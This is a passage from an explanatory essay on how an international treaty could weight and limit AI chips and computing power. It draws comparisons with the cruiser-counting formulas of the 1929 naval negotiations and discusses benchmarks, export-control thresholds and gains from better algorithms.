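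The two measures also grow at different rates. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both continued at those rates for a second year, the first would grow about 21-fold over the two years and the second less than 7-fold. A government could stay within a limit on operations and still add inference capacity much faster than the treaty's drafters expected.

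Whether the index is a better unit depends on the treaty. Scher and colleagues mainly want to stop large training runs, and an index of inference could be misleading about those. It would be more useful for a treaty concerned with how many AI agents a country can run.

Epoch also estimates that a GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, although both use the same generation of silicon. The difference is that GB300s work in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight. The General Board had argued that a navy's strength was not the sum of its ships' strengths, and the same is true of chips here. A treaty would have to weight whole installations, and owners can rearrange them.

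### Who would choose the weights?

In 1929 the Americans chose their factors privately and did not give them to the British. Doing the same with chips would be harder, because companies publish specifications, outside groups test the hardware, and anyone with two chips can run the same model on both. The gun factor could not be tested that way, since a direct test would have required a battle between two cruisers.

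Testing does not settle which result should count, however. Nexithon Technologies describes two tests of the same Nvidia system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, from November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced nearly 49,000 tokens a second, but each user got only about 32, and some waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens a second, about 161 for each user. Which result matters more depends on whether somebody wants a lot of work done cheaply or a quick answer.

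Researchers who compare chips have been moving away from single scores. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London that maps cost, speed and accuracy for different kinds of hardware. "There is no single winner to crown," the team says. This works for buyers, because each can choose the chip that suits them, but a treaty limiting computing power needs one number, or at least a short list of limits.

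Testing chips under a treaty would also reverse the usual incentive to inflate scores. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says companies often enter benchmarks with software written specially to score well. A government with a limited allowance of computing power would want its own chips to score low, just as the American and British governments had reason to want their own cruisers rated low.

A government could easily make its servers score badly by having them tested without extra shared storage for work they had already done, then adding the storage after the inspectors left. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, tested an eight-chip server with and without such storage. According to Nexithon Technologies, the storage raised the output of the same chips 3.7 times. WEKA sells such storage and has an interest in the result, but even a much smaller gain would matter. Theoretical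 figures such as TPP are harder to manipulate because they depend on the chip's design, which is a good reason to use them even though they are cruder.

### Keeping the weights current

A cruiser was supposed to last 20 years, so a gun factor might have served for a few years before ships like the Mogami made it obsolete. Chips change much faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. The Decoder noted in January 2026 that the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. The H100 can still serve as a unit, but comparisons with a chip that few people buy will gradually become less informative.

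Export officials have struggled to keep up with slower change than this. In 2006 they admitted that they had "repeatedly overlooked" an old limit in one section of their regulations while raising the main limit several times. The GAO (2006), which audits the government for Congress, notes that the President last raised the threshold for high-performance computers in 2002.

International agreement adds to the delay. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reprints a rule that raised the threshold for Adjusted Peak Performance. The governments involved agreed to the change in December 2009. The President reported it to Congress fourteen months later, in February 2011. At the recent rate of growth, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity would nearly triple in fourteen months.

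Scher and colleagues expect their numbers to need revision and would have a technical body recommend changes, but the United States and China could each veto them. A country that had bought many chips undervalued by the old weights would have a strong reason to block new weights, much as a navy with many light cruisers would have resisted a higher gun factor.

### Better algorithms

The yardstick discounted older ships because they lost value with age. A computing operation instead becomes more valuable over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. A treaty on computing power could in theory lower its limits to match, much like an age factor in reverse.

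That would be fairly simple if a better method saved the same proportion of operations in every training run. If the saving depends on the size of the run, no single factor will work. Suppose a new method needs only half the usual operations at 10²², a quarter at 10²³ and an eighth at 10²⁴. Inspectors who had tested it only on small runs would halve the limit, from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³. A developer who trained a model right up to the new limit would get a result that once needed more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, over three times the original limit.

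To measure the saving properly, inspectors would have to repeat large training runs, which the treaty exists to prevent, or rely on companies' private records. Scher and colleagues do not propose such a factor. They set the limit below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations they estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would restrict research into better methods. This avoids having to calculate a factor but is more intrusive, since inspectors would have to find out what researchers are working on as well as how they are using their chips.

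### Would rivals want different chips?

Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted large ones, mainly because of where their bases and trade routes were. The United States and China have no equally permanent difference in the chips they want. Companies in both countries train and run models, and they can change the type of chip they buy much faster than a navy can replace its cruisers.

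Some differences could still develop. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that running AI agents will require more specialised hardware, because some uses need much more memory per operation than others. Export controls can also create differences. A country that can buy H20s but not H100s ends up with chips that are poor for training but good for some kinds of inference. It would prefer a treaty that counted TPP, under which its chips score low, while its rival would have reason to insist on counting memory bandwidth.

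### Rules for others and rules for oneself

The American formulas have lasted far longer than the yardstick, but they were easier to put into effect. The United States can set the TPP threshold without China's agreement and change the test when a new chip appears, whereas the yardstick could not limit British cruisers until MacDonald accepted it.

Other governments did agree to Adjusted Peak Performance. The United States proposed the 0.75 threshold in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the group accepted it that December. This shows that many governments can agree on rough weights within a few months. But they were agreeing on which exports to restrict, and the weights did not limit the computers any of them could own. China, whose computers had influenced the choice of threshold, was not a member.

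A treaty on AI might also need less precision than the cruiser treaty. In September 1929 the British and American cruiser plans were within 7 percent of each other in tonnage, and both governments wanted parity, so a small change in the gun factor could put either navy ahead. Scher and colleagues propose the same limit for everyone, 16 H100-equivalents, rather than parity. If that limit is low enough, an error of 20 or 30 percent in a chip's weight would not matter much.

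The United States and China are also not close to equal in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent. The average Chinese chip would need to count for about seven times its rated performance to make the two equal. Weights could still cause trouble if a treaty set national shares, but they would probably not change which country was ahead.

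Those shares are based on where the chips are, but a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. A cruiser served the navy that owned it, but negotiators of a treaty with national limits on computing power would have to decide whether chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents count towards Malaysia's total or China's.
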